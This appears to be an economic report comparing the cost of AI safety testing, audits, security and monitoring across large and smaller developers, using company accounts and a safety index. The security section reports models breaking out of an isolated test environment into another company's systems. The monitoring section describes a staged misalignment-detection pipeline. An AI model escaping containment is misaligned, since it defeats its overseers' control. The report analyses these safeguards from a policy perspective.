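| 1 | Tests the model over weeks or a few months and largely trusts what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
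| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over several months and repeats some of the company's tests | Problems in areas outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Has continuous access to all the company's activities for several years | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

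Developers can realistically buy only the first two levels of audit. Brundage and colleagues consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. They recommend the first level for every developer whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the front. The first recommendation would cover any smaller developer that keeps up. At the third level, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay. A smaller developer might then avoid the fee, depending on who pays and how the payer raises the money.

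Audit fees are mostly fixed, because auditing a small company takes the same specialists as auditing a large one. A developer with fewer systems and fewer staff to interview may pay somewhat less. Besides paying the fee, the developer has to provide compute, secure access to the model and employees who can answer auditors' questions, and a new release or a serious incident can trigger another review. Automation could make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors may need more computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. Audits are still voluntary in most places, though MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois will require them of large developers from 2028.

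### Keeping a model secure

Security is the hardest safety cost to estimate. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could stop, from amateurs at the first level to top-priority operations by the most capable states at the fifth. The levels don't come with prices, but they explain why most of the cost is fixed. The attacker's strength depends on how valuable the model is, so a small company with a valuable model faces the same thieves as a large one.

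OpenAI tightened its security after its own models broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, lists the changes. The company now runs code written by its models in stronger isolation, cuts risky work off from the internet and is automating tests of these barriers against simulated attacks. Engineers had to check each kind of research work before it could resume. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure.

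Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute alone to investigate the breach. The cost of an investigation depends on how much activity there is to examine, so a smaller developer would probably pay less. But it can't budget for an investigation as it can for an audit, and even an unexpected $1 million cost is harder to absorb for a company that can't quickly raise more money.

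A developer that releases its weights openly avoids some of these costs. It doesn't need to guard a model against theft once anyone can download it. It still has to protect its customers' data, its unreleased models and the computers it trains on, since an intruder could tamper with a model before release. The developer can monitor customers who use the model on its own servers, but it can't see how people use copies elsewhere, block those users or take back a version that turns out to be dangerous. Users can also retrain their copies to refuse fewer requests. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model.

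### Monitoring and other running costs

OpenAI's August post also gives the clearest published estimate of how much compute monitoring uses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot by type of work. After the July breach, the company extended automatic checks to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation in which a model at or above a certain strength uses tools. On 7 August it found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it then began to monitor all of that model's work with tools.

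The 20 percent overhead applies only to the compute used to run agents inside the company. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on compute, of which $10 million runs internal agents. Monitoring them at OpenAI's rate would cost $2 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of all compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. Absorbing the cost is easier for a company with plenty of investors than for one that needs every sale to cover its costs.

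The system works in stages to save computing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists them. Probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity, come first. Another model then reviews suspicious cases, automated agents investigate the most serious ones, and people respond to what remains. If the probes add a share p to the cost, and a fraction f of the work goes on to a review that costs r times as much as the original work, the total overhead is

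p + f × r

In a hypothetical case where p is 1 percent, f is 5 percent and r is 1, the overhead is 6 percent, compared with 100 percent for reviewing everything. The accuracy of the first stage matters a lot, because if the probes raise false alarms on 20 percent of the work, the overhead rises to 21 percent.

Filters for customers' conversations have become much cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes models that screen questions and answers for help with weapons and similar dangers, and reports that they added 23.7 percent to inference compute. A redesigned version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks all traffic with a probe that needs little compute, sends the suspicious part to a stronger filter, and adds about 1 percent. A smaller developer that copies the later design can avoid most of the compute the first version needed, provided it has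 engineers who can build and maintain it.

Staffing adds a fixed cost to monitoring. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. A week has 168 hours, so covering one role around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, and covering three roles takes at least 13. These people can do other work between alerts, but the burden would be far heavier for a company with 100 employees than it is for OpenAI.

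Pausing training also costs money. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. A developer that has rented chips in advance pays for them even when they are idle. If it spends $60 million a year on compute and has to leave all of it idle for two weeks, it loses about $2.3 million. OpenAI could move some of its chips to other work, since it continued with smaller training runs, other research and customer products. A small company with a single large training run has fewer other uses for its chips, and its rivals may release a model during the pause. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

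### What the bill comes to

The fixed testing costs in the table below recur with each important new model. "Measured" means that someone did the work and reported its cost.

| Item | Price | Kind of cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two automated red-teaming runs | $116 | Fixed | Measured |
| One model on nine agent benchmarks, once | About $4,400 | Fixed, but lower for models that are cheap to run | Average of measured costs |
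| The same, eight times | About $36,000 | As above | Estimate |
| One person timed on a 160-hour task | $8,000 or more | Fixed | Estimate |
| One unpublished software flaw | $50,000–100,000 | Fixed | Evaluator's estimate |
| 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming | $50,000 or more | Fixed | Estimate from measured hours |
| Human trial, 100 people for eight weeks | $1.6 million in pay | Fixed | Estimate |
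| Outside audit, level 1 | $300,000–600,000 | Fixed | Loose estimate |
| Outside audit, level 2 | $1 million or more | Fixed | Loose estimate |
| Monitoring of agents inside the company | About 20% of the inference compute covered | Proportional | OpenAI's estimate |
| Filters on customers' conversations | About 1% to 24% of inference compute | Proportional | Measured |
| Investigation of a serious breach | $4–15 million at OpenAI | Irregular | Outside experts' estimate |

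A modest programme might include automated red-teaming, the nine benchmarks with repeats, 1,000 hours of expert time and a level 1 audit. It would cost roughly $390,000 to $690,000, most of it for the audit. A more thorough programme might replace that audit with a level 2 audit and add ten software flaws, the eight-week human trial and ten 160-hour tasks, each timed on three people. It would cost at least $3.4 million to $3.9 million, before salaries, security and monitoring. A serious programme could therefore plausibly have a fixed cost of about $5 million, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

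The basic tests are so cheap that their price can't explain why a company with tens of millions of dollars for compute would skip them. It may lack the staff to run them well, or its managers may not want the results. The best tests of biological and cyber risk seem to cost several million dollars, which is a more believable obstacle.

Most of the expensive items also use little compute. If chip prices fell by a quarter, auditors' fees and volunteers' pay would stay the same, and the thorough programme would cost almost as much as before. Cheaper chips would help mainly by leaving the company with more cash. Monitoring would get cheaper, though, because most of its cost is compute.

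### What smaller developers can get free

Free software removes much of the cost of building tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* published the program that runs its benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a widely used tool for running benchmarks, and the *AstaBench* toolkit works with tests in Inspect's format. Developers still have to pay for the computing and for someone who understands the results.

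Researchers can also share results. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping runs of the same benchmark, and promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for publishing detailed results. Sharing would save outsiders a lot of money. It does less for a developer with a new model, who can reuse older models' scores for comparison but has to pay to test the new one because nobody has tested it yet.

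Several companies and research groups offer open safeguard models, which read a conversation and flag harmful content. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, lists Llama Guard, WildGuard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma as examples in *LLM evaluation future predictions 2027 2028*. It says checking text with such small models costs about a tenth as much as asking a large model to judge it.

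A safeguard model is free to download but costs money to run, and the relative cost is higher for a developer with a small model. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use. A safeguard with 8 billion weights that reads every conversation adds about 8 percent to the cost of running a model that uses 100 billion, but it doubles the cost of running one that uses 8 billion. A smaller safeguard costs less to run but may miss more. Attackers can also download an open safeguard and practise against it until they find something it doesn't catch.

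Governments test some models at public expense. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but the models were already public, so the results came too late to influence their release. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation. Like METR, government institutes have limited staff and good reasons to focus on the strongest models.

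The free material is scarcest for the most serious dangers. A good test of biological weapons knowledge contains questions and answers that are unsafe to publish, and a cybersecurity test built on unpublished flaws loses its value once it is public. A smaller developer can approach the groups that hold such tests, but it needs their agreement and time. Free material also can't replace a security team or staff to respond to alerts overnight.

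## What company accounts show

A company has to publish its accounts before it can sell shares to the public, so outsiders know more about MiniMax and Z.ai than about most developers of their size. Epoch AI compared figures from the two companies' Hong Kong listing documents with an estimate for Anthropic. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. The columns cover periods of different lengths, so the ratios in the last three rows are easier to compare than the totals.

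| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including everything else | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | Included in staff | 86 | 48 |
| All compute as a share of expenses | 70% | 57% | 62% |
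| R&D compute as a share of expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| R&D compute divided by revenue | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

### Compute's share of spending

In these figures, compute makes up a smaller share of expenses at MiniMax and Z.ai than at Anthropic. The share would be larger if compute squeezed smaller developers by taking up more of their budgets. R&D compute does take a larger share at Z.ai, but Z.ai spends very little on inference because it has so few customers.

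The Anthropic column is the least reliable, because Epoch AI had to work backwards from press reports of the company's projections. A loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion implies expenses of $9.7 billion. A gross margin of 40 percent (the part of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) implies $2.7 billion of inference compute. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (September 2026) gives better figures, from a draft of the company's share-sale document. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's estimate for compute was close, but Anthropic spent $5.3 billion on everything else, compared with the $2.9 billion implied by Epoch AI's estimates. The projected loss left out depreciation and some similar charges, which may explain part of the gap. The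 newer figures lower compute's share of Anthropic's expenses from 70 to 58 percent, about the same as at the two smaller companies.

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts for 2025. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which puts total costs at about $34 billion. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, roughly indicate how much OpenAI spent on compute. They totaled about $16.7 billion: $10.59 billion of research and development spending and, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81 percent of the $7.5 billion cost of serving customers. Some of that money may have paid for other things, and OpenAI may also have rented compute from other suppliers. Reports give different figures for OpenAI's net loss, which depends on how accountants value investors'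 stakes, but the same figure for its operating loss.

The next table, also in millions of dollars, adds OpenAI's figures for 2024 and Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's compute figure is Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion, and Anthropic's figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Total costs | Compute | Compute as a share of costs | Compute divided by revenue |
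|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 312 | 192 | 62% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 314 | 180 | 57% | 3.4 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 12,480 | 6,800 | 54% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,600 | 12,650 | 7,330 | 58% | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | 33,990 | About 16,700 | 49% | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,286 | 16,979 | 8,945 | 53% | 0.5 |

Compute makes up between 50 and 60 percent of costs in every row, even though revenue in the last row is about 600 times that in the first. Smaller developers therefore don't seem to spend an unusually large share of their budgets on compute. But the fixed costs of safety have to come out of the remaining 40 percent or so, which is $120 million at Z.ai over six months and several billion dollars at Anthropic.

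The figures for the two smaller companies are also uncertain. In their study of final training runs, Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table has $142 million for only the last three of those quarters. Both figures can be right only if the sources define R&D compute differently. If MiniMax spent the $141 million evenly over the year, it spent about $106 million in the nine months, and compute's share of its expenses was 46 percent instead of 57. For Z.ai, one source gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, and the other gives $216 million for a full year that includes that half. Either Z.ai's spending jumped more than fivefold from one half of that year to the next, or the definitions differ. The $216 million covers only fees to outside suppliers, and Z.ai also owns some of its hardware.

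### Compute and revenue

The ratio of R&D compute to revenue is a better indicator of a possible squeeze than compute's share of expenses, because customers pay for inference compute but not directly for R&D compute. When a company wins more customers, its inference bill and income both grow. But it has to pay for R&D compute before it can sell the resulting model, whether or not anyone buys it. If R&D compute costs more than the company's whole revenue, investors or lenders have to cover the difference, even if staff, offices and inference cost nothing.

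After paying for inference compute, MiniMax had $15 million left from nine months of sales and Z.ai had $18 million left from six months. Their R&D compute cost about ten times those amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $1.8 billion left and spent a little over twice that on R&D compute. At MiniMax and Z.ai, any safety team and the researchers who want more chips therefore both rely on investors' money.

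The ratio also shows how exposed a company is to chip prices. If R&D compute became 10 percent more expensive, Z.ai would need another $18 million every six months to do the same work, or two-thirds of its revenue. MiniMax would need another $14 million over nine months, about a quarter of its revenue. The same increase would have cost Anthropic 9 percent of its revenue in 2025. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's entire compute bill was 55 percent of its revenue, so it could have paid for compute out of sales even after a large price rise.

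A high ratio of compute cost to revenue is normal for a young company. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute cost twice its revenue. Revenue then grew 14-fold in a year, while compute spending grew less than fourfold. MiniMax and Z.ai may follow the same path, and investors who expect this may be willing to cover their losses in the meantime. The ratio measures how much a company depends on investors, but whether it faces a financing constraint depends on how willing those investors are to fund it.

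### Who is short of money

OpenAI and Anthropic have lost far more money than MiniMax and Z.ai, but they have had little trouble raising more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, almost six times its 2025 operating loss. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about two and a half more years of losses at that year's rate. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company then had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that it has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion.

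Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than it has in cash. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Reuters reports $518 billion and describes it as spending for the coming year. That is hard to believe, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. These obligations almost certainly run over many years. They could still leave the company short of money if sales were lower than expected, and nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that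 financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute at the leading companies.

MiniMax's expenses exceeded its revenue by $261 million over nine months, or $29 million a month. At Z.ai the gap was $285 million over six months, or about $48 million a month. At those rates, $500 million of new money would last MiniMax 17 months and Z.ai less than 11. The money would last a little longer in practice, because Epoch AI's expense figures include pay given in shares rather than cash. But both companies' spending has probably grown since, which would shorten the time.

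When both companies listed in January 2026, they sold shares to the public while spending at least six dollars for every dollar they earned, so they could evidently raise money on a large scale. But they may have listed because private investors had grown reluctant to cover such losses. Mistral raised a new round in 2026 without listing. A company that can raise money may still not have enough, because investors may set a limit well below what its managers would like to spend.

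Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With less revenue to show, a smaller Chinese developer that needs more money has to persuade investors with forecasts of future sales, and it may find it harder to justify spending that doesn't help produce those sales.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, the year it published its first safety framework. Z.ai's compute bill for the first half of 2025, doubled to cover a full year, comes to $384 million. So a company with roughly Z.ai's compute bill could afford to employ safety researchers and write detailed rules for testing. However, Anthropic had early backing from Amazon and Google, which both invested billions of dollars in it and supplied its compute. Z.ai may have had much less freedom to add costs. The comparison suggests that a compute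 bill of this size doesn't rule out serious safety work, but it can't show how the same bill affects a company with less generous backers.

### How much compute a released model needs

The argument that compute spending crowds out safety spending assumes that a developer needs all the compute it buys. Denain and Wu's estimates help test this assumption because they separate final training runs from all other R&D compute. Final runs cost about $480 million at OpenAI in 2024 (9.6 percent of its R&D compute spending), $32 million at MiniMax (22.6 percent) and $27 million at Z.ai (12.3 percent).

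To get these figures, Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations each released model took to train, including models released without enough technical detail to work out the number directly. They then estimated how long a chip would need to do those calculations and multiplied the hours by a rental price of between $1.50 and $3 an hour. They matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it.

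MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Its training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40 percent of the company's spending on final training in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, almost the same as Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final training but still counts the experiments that went into it. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the differences between them don't mean much.

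MiniMax spent about $109 million in a year on R&D compute other than final training runs, and Z.ai spent about $189 million. A $20 million safety programme would equal 18 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 11 percent at Z.ai. In principle, either company could pay for the programme by running fewer experiments and still train models of the same size.

Companies that ran fewer experiments might end up with worse models, because experiments show them how to use the final training run well, and nobody knows in advance which experiments will be useful. The accounts therefore don't show how much of the compute bill is necessary. They do suggest that managers have some choice about it, more than they would if the bill were for one large training run that they had to complete or abandon.

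Safety spending looks larger when compared with the cost of final runs than with the cost of all R&D compute. Developers and journalists often give the cost of the final run as the cost of a model. A $5 million testing programme would add almost a fifth to the $27 million that Z.ai spent on final runs, but a little over 2 percent to its total spending on R&D compute.

### Looking for safety in the accounts

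OpenAI's accounts, as TechSpot reports them, divide costs into broad functions such as research and development, cost of revenue, and sales and marketing. Safety work could fall under any of these, so the accounts don't show how much OpenAI spent on it. They do show that sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. One percent of that increase would pay for two safety programmes of $20 million each.

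Anthropic's share-sale document discusses safety at length. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, searched it for mentions of safety and regulation, and quotes warnings that a safety incident could badly damage the business and that the rules Anthropic supports "could increase our compliance burdens". The quoted passages include no estimate of what those burdens would cost. Mowshowitz thinks the document is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company to investors. If so, a company selling shares may have a reason to avoid showing how much it spends on safety, even when it spends a lot.

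Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at MiniMax and Z.ai puts an upper limit on some kinds of safety spending. Any fees for outside auditors or testers would be part of spending on things other than compute and staff, which was $86 million at MiniMax over nine months and $48 million at Z.ai over six. That amount also had to cover marketing, offices and lawyers. A $300,000 audit would have been too small to notice in these totals, but a $20 million outside programme would have been visible, at least to someone with the detailed accounts.

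The number of safety staff is another possible guide. According to testimony at a trial in May 2026, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that month that OpenAI earned about $6.5 million of revenue per employee. The company's monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025. These figures imply a workforce of a little under 4,000, so about one employee in 20 would work on safety. OpenAI has probably grown since then, so the true proportion is likely to be somewhat lower.

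Safety staff can make up one in 20 employees and still account for much less than one-twentieth of spending. If each of the 200 people costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), together they cost $100 million, or 0.3 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2025. Most of the company's money goes on compute, and the headcount doesn't show how much of that compute the safety staff can use. The headcount also leaves out contractors and outside testers, and it depends on who counts as a safety worker.

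The same proportion would pay for a small safety team at a smaller developer. Annualized staff costs were about $64 million at MiniMax and $144 million at Z.ai. A twentieth of that would be $3.2 million at MiniMax and $7.2 million at Z.ai, enough for about 20 and 50 safety staff respectively at $150,000 per person. Twenty people could run standard tests and some red-teaming, but they would struggle to cover alerts around the clock as well, since filling three roles at all hours takes at least 13 people.

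### A fixed safety programme in three budgets

Suppose each of the three companies ran the same safety programme for $20 million a year. Each might spend $5 million on tests and outside audits, $12 million on 80 safety and security staff at $150,000 each, and $3 million on equipment and compute. The price of tests and audits supports the $5 million figure fairly well, but the other two are guesses, and American salaries would be higher. This would be an ambitious programme for a company of MiniMax's size.

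Multiplying MiniMax's nine-month figures by four-thirds and doubling Z.ai's half-year figures gives annual expenses of $419 million and $624 million. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's at $9.7 billion. Without compute, the totals are $179 million for MiniMax, $240 million for Z.ai and $2.9 billion for Anthropic. The table shows the programme's cost as a share of total expenses and, in brackets, of expenses without compute. The other rows show cheaper and more expensive programmes, starting with basic testing and a simple outside audit, which might cost $700,000.

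| Annual cost of the programme | MiniMax | Z.ai | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | 0.2% (0.4%) | 0.1% (0.3%) | Under 0.01% (0.02%) |
| $5 million | 1.2% (2.8%) | 0.8% (2.1%) | 0.05% (0.2%) |
| $20 million | 4.8% (11%) | 3.2% (8%) | 0.2% (0.7%) |
| $50 million | 12% (28%) | 8% (21%) | 0.5% (1.7%) |

The $20 million programme is more than 20 times as large a share of MiniMax's budget as of Anthropic's. With the higher expenses in Anthropic's draft prospectus, the ratio would be about 30. The $20 million covers all of MiniMax's spending for 17 days, Z.ai's for 12 days and Anthropic's for 18 hours.

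Anthropic would also spend more on safety measures whose cost rises with compute use, which narrows the gap a little. If filtering customers' conversations adds 1 percent to inference compute, it would cost Anthropic $27 million a year, more than the whole fixed programme. It would cost MiniMax about $500,000 and Z.ai less than $200,000. The fixed programme and the filters together would take about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's expenses and 4.9 percent of MiniMax's, which is still ten times the share.

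MiniMax could probably afford the $20 million programme, which is 4.8 percent of its budget. The programme would take all of the roughly $20 million that the company has left from a year's sales after paying for inference compute. But MiniMax already spends 20 times that amount with investors' support, and the programme would only raise its annual loss from $348 million to $368 million. The $5 million programme would cost either company about 1 percent of its budget, so a developer that skips it can't plausibly blame the total cost of compute alone.

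MiniMax spends about $240 million a year on compute and Z.ai about $384 million. A discount of 8 percent at MiniMax or 5 percent at Z.ai would save about $20 million, enough to pay for the programme. Rental prices for chips can easily move by more than 8 percent in a year. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute and Z.ai most of it, so lower prices could reach both companies as soon as their contracts allow. The price of compute therefore greatly affects what else they can afford.

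These calculations don't show what managers would do with the savings. The same $20 million would raise MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute by 14 percent, based on Denain and Wu's figure, and a company trying to catch up with its rivals might well prefer that. The example also assumes that all three companies need the same programme, although a developer with a weaker or open-weight model may need less. If MiniMax needs $5 million of safety work and Anthropic needs $200 million, that would be 1.2 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 2.1 percent of Anthropic's.

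## Whether larger developers have better safety practices

Safety practices are easier to observe than safety spending, because developers publish test results and policies, and outsiders can test the models. If computing costs squeeze safety spending at smaller developers, their practices should be weaker than those of richer companies, and the difference should be greatest for the most expensive safety work.

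### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark scores up to 3 June 2026, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts on AI research and governance then gave each company letter grades in six areas. Experts could skip areas, and they decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's score in an area is the average of the experts' grades, with an A counting as 4 points and an F as 0. Its overall score is the average across the six areas.

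| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
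| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, run by the company and by outsiders. Current harms covers safety benchmarks and real incidents. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance includes whistleblower protection.

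The reviewers applied the same standards to companies of every size, so a small developer gets no credit for doing a lot with little money. The grades are useful here because they reflect what a company did, regardless of how hard that was to afford.

### Company size and overall scores

The four largest developers took the top four places, as we would expect if computing costs squeezed safety spending at smaller ones. If grades were unrelated to size, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But the rest of the ranking fits a financial explanation much less well.

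Alibaba Cloud and xAI are both well funded, but their scores average 0.76. That is much closer to the average for the three smaller developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral (0.56), than to the average for the four giants (2.07).

xAI is the clearest case of a company with plenty of money and weak practices. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. xAI has a published safety framework, but no procedure links the danger thresholds in it to decisions about releasing a model. Reviewers also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. In the previous edition, xAI ranked fourth. It can't plausibly blame its decline on the price of a testing programme that costs a few million dollars. This doesn't rule out a squeeze at poorer companies, but it does show that a developer can end up with a failing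 grade without one.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud make a better comparison because both work under Chinese rules, but Alibaba is far larger. Their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, too small a gap to be meaningful with seven reviewers. Neither has published a safety framework. Alibaba has two teams working on safety, one for its Qwen models and one for security across the company, and reviewers gave both companies some credit for having dedicated safety staff. DeepSeek, also Chinese, scored about half as high as either.

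In the previous edition, Meta came sixth of eight, behind xAI and at least one smaller developer. By summer it had published a more detailed safety framework and a long report on the risks of its Muse Spark model, and had risen to fourth. Reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. Meta could have afforded this work earlier, so the improvement is more likely due to a change in managers' priorities than to a change in its finances.

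Among the four largest developers, having more money doesn't lead to a higher safety score. Anthropic scored highest, although it spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025. Computing costs could still squeeze safety spending at smaller developers, because more money shouldn't make much difference to whether a company does safety work once it can easily pay the fixed costs.

Four large developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some made a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These companies are responding to their rivals despite having so much money, as models of AI races predict, and it isn't clear that cheaper chips would change that.

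### Costly and cheap practices

Overall scores combine work that costs millions of dollars with work that takes a lawyer a few weeks. A developer that takes safety seriously but is short of money can be expected to do the cheap work and skip the expensive work. The index's evidence on individual practices can be used to check this.

All four giants reported testing whether their main models could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some of these tests needed many specialists. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD holders on one set of laboratory questions and 12 on another. xAI ran a smaller programme, mostly standard sets of questions, and reported nothing on automating AI research. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral reported no tests for dangerous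 capabilities. Z.ai published its model's score on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

DeepSeek and Mistral could have run the question sets that xAI used, probably for no more than a few thousand dollars, and published the results. The gap in testing therefore does not look like a sign that computing costs squeezed their safety spending.

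Human trials are among the most expensive items. No company ran one on the model that the reviewers graded. Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and helped to fund a laboratory trial that included Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. Even an eight-week trial would be a trivial expense for any of these companies. Time may be the greater obstacle, since a trial that takes months could finish after the next model is out.

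None of the nine developers paid independent experts to check its safety evaluations, either. A simple audit would cost the largest developers very little. So large and small developers do not differ on two of the most expensive practices, because none of the nine did either one.

The largest developers do differ from the rest in having outsiders test their models before release. OpenAI named five organisations that tested GPT-5.5, and Meta named eight that had worked on Muse Spark. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the other four companies disclosed none. The cost to the developer varies a lot. OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers, but the British and American government institutes have no financial ties to the company. The British institute was the only outside tester that Anthropic named for Claude Opus 4.7. A smaller developer might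 therefore get some testing without paying a fee, if a public institute had the time and thought its model important enough.

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, cost little unless someone finds one. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that breaks a model's safeguards across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a method that broke its safeguards on five biology questions. xAI has a bounty for ordinary software flaws but excludes the behaviour of its models. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have no public programme.

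The next table shows how many companies in each group did each kind of work. The costs are rough estimates, and money could matter only for the work in the first five rows.

| Practice | Cost to the developer | Four giants | Alibaba Cloud and xAI | Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Thousands to millions of dollars | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Human trial on the graded model | $1 million or more | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
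| Independent review of its own evaluations | $300,000 or more | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Outside testing before release | From staff time to large fees | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Bug bounty that covers AI models | Up to $35,000 per serious flaw | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Published safety framework | Staff time | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Published whistleblowing policy | Staff time | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
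| Published description of how models should behave | Staff time | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Answers to the survey | Staff time | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |

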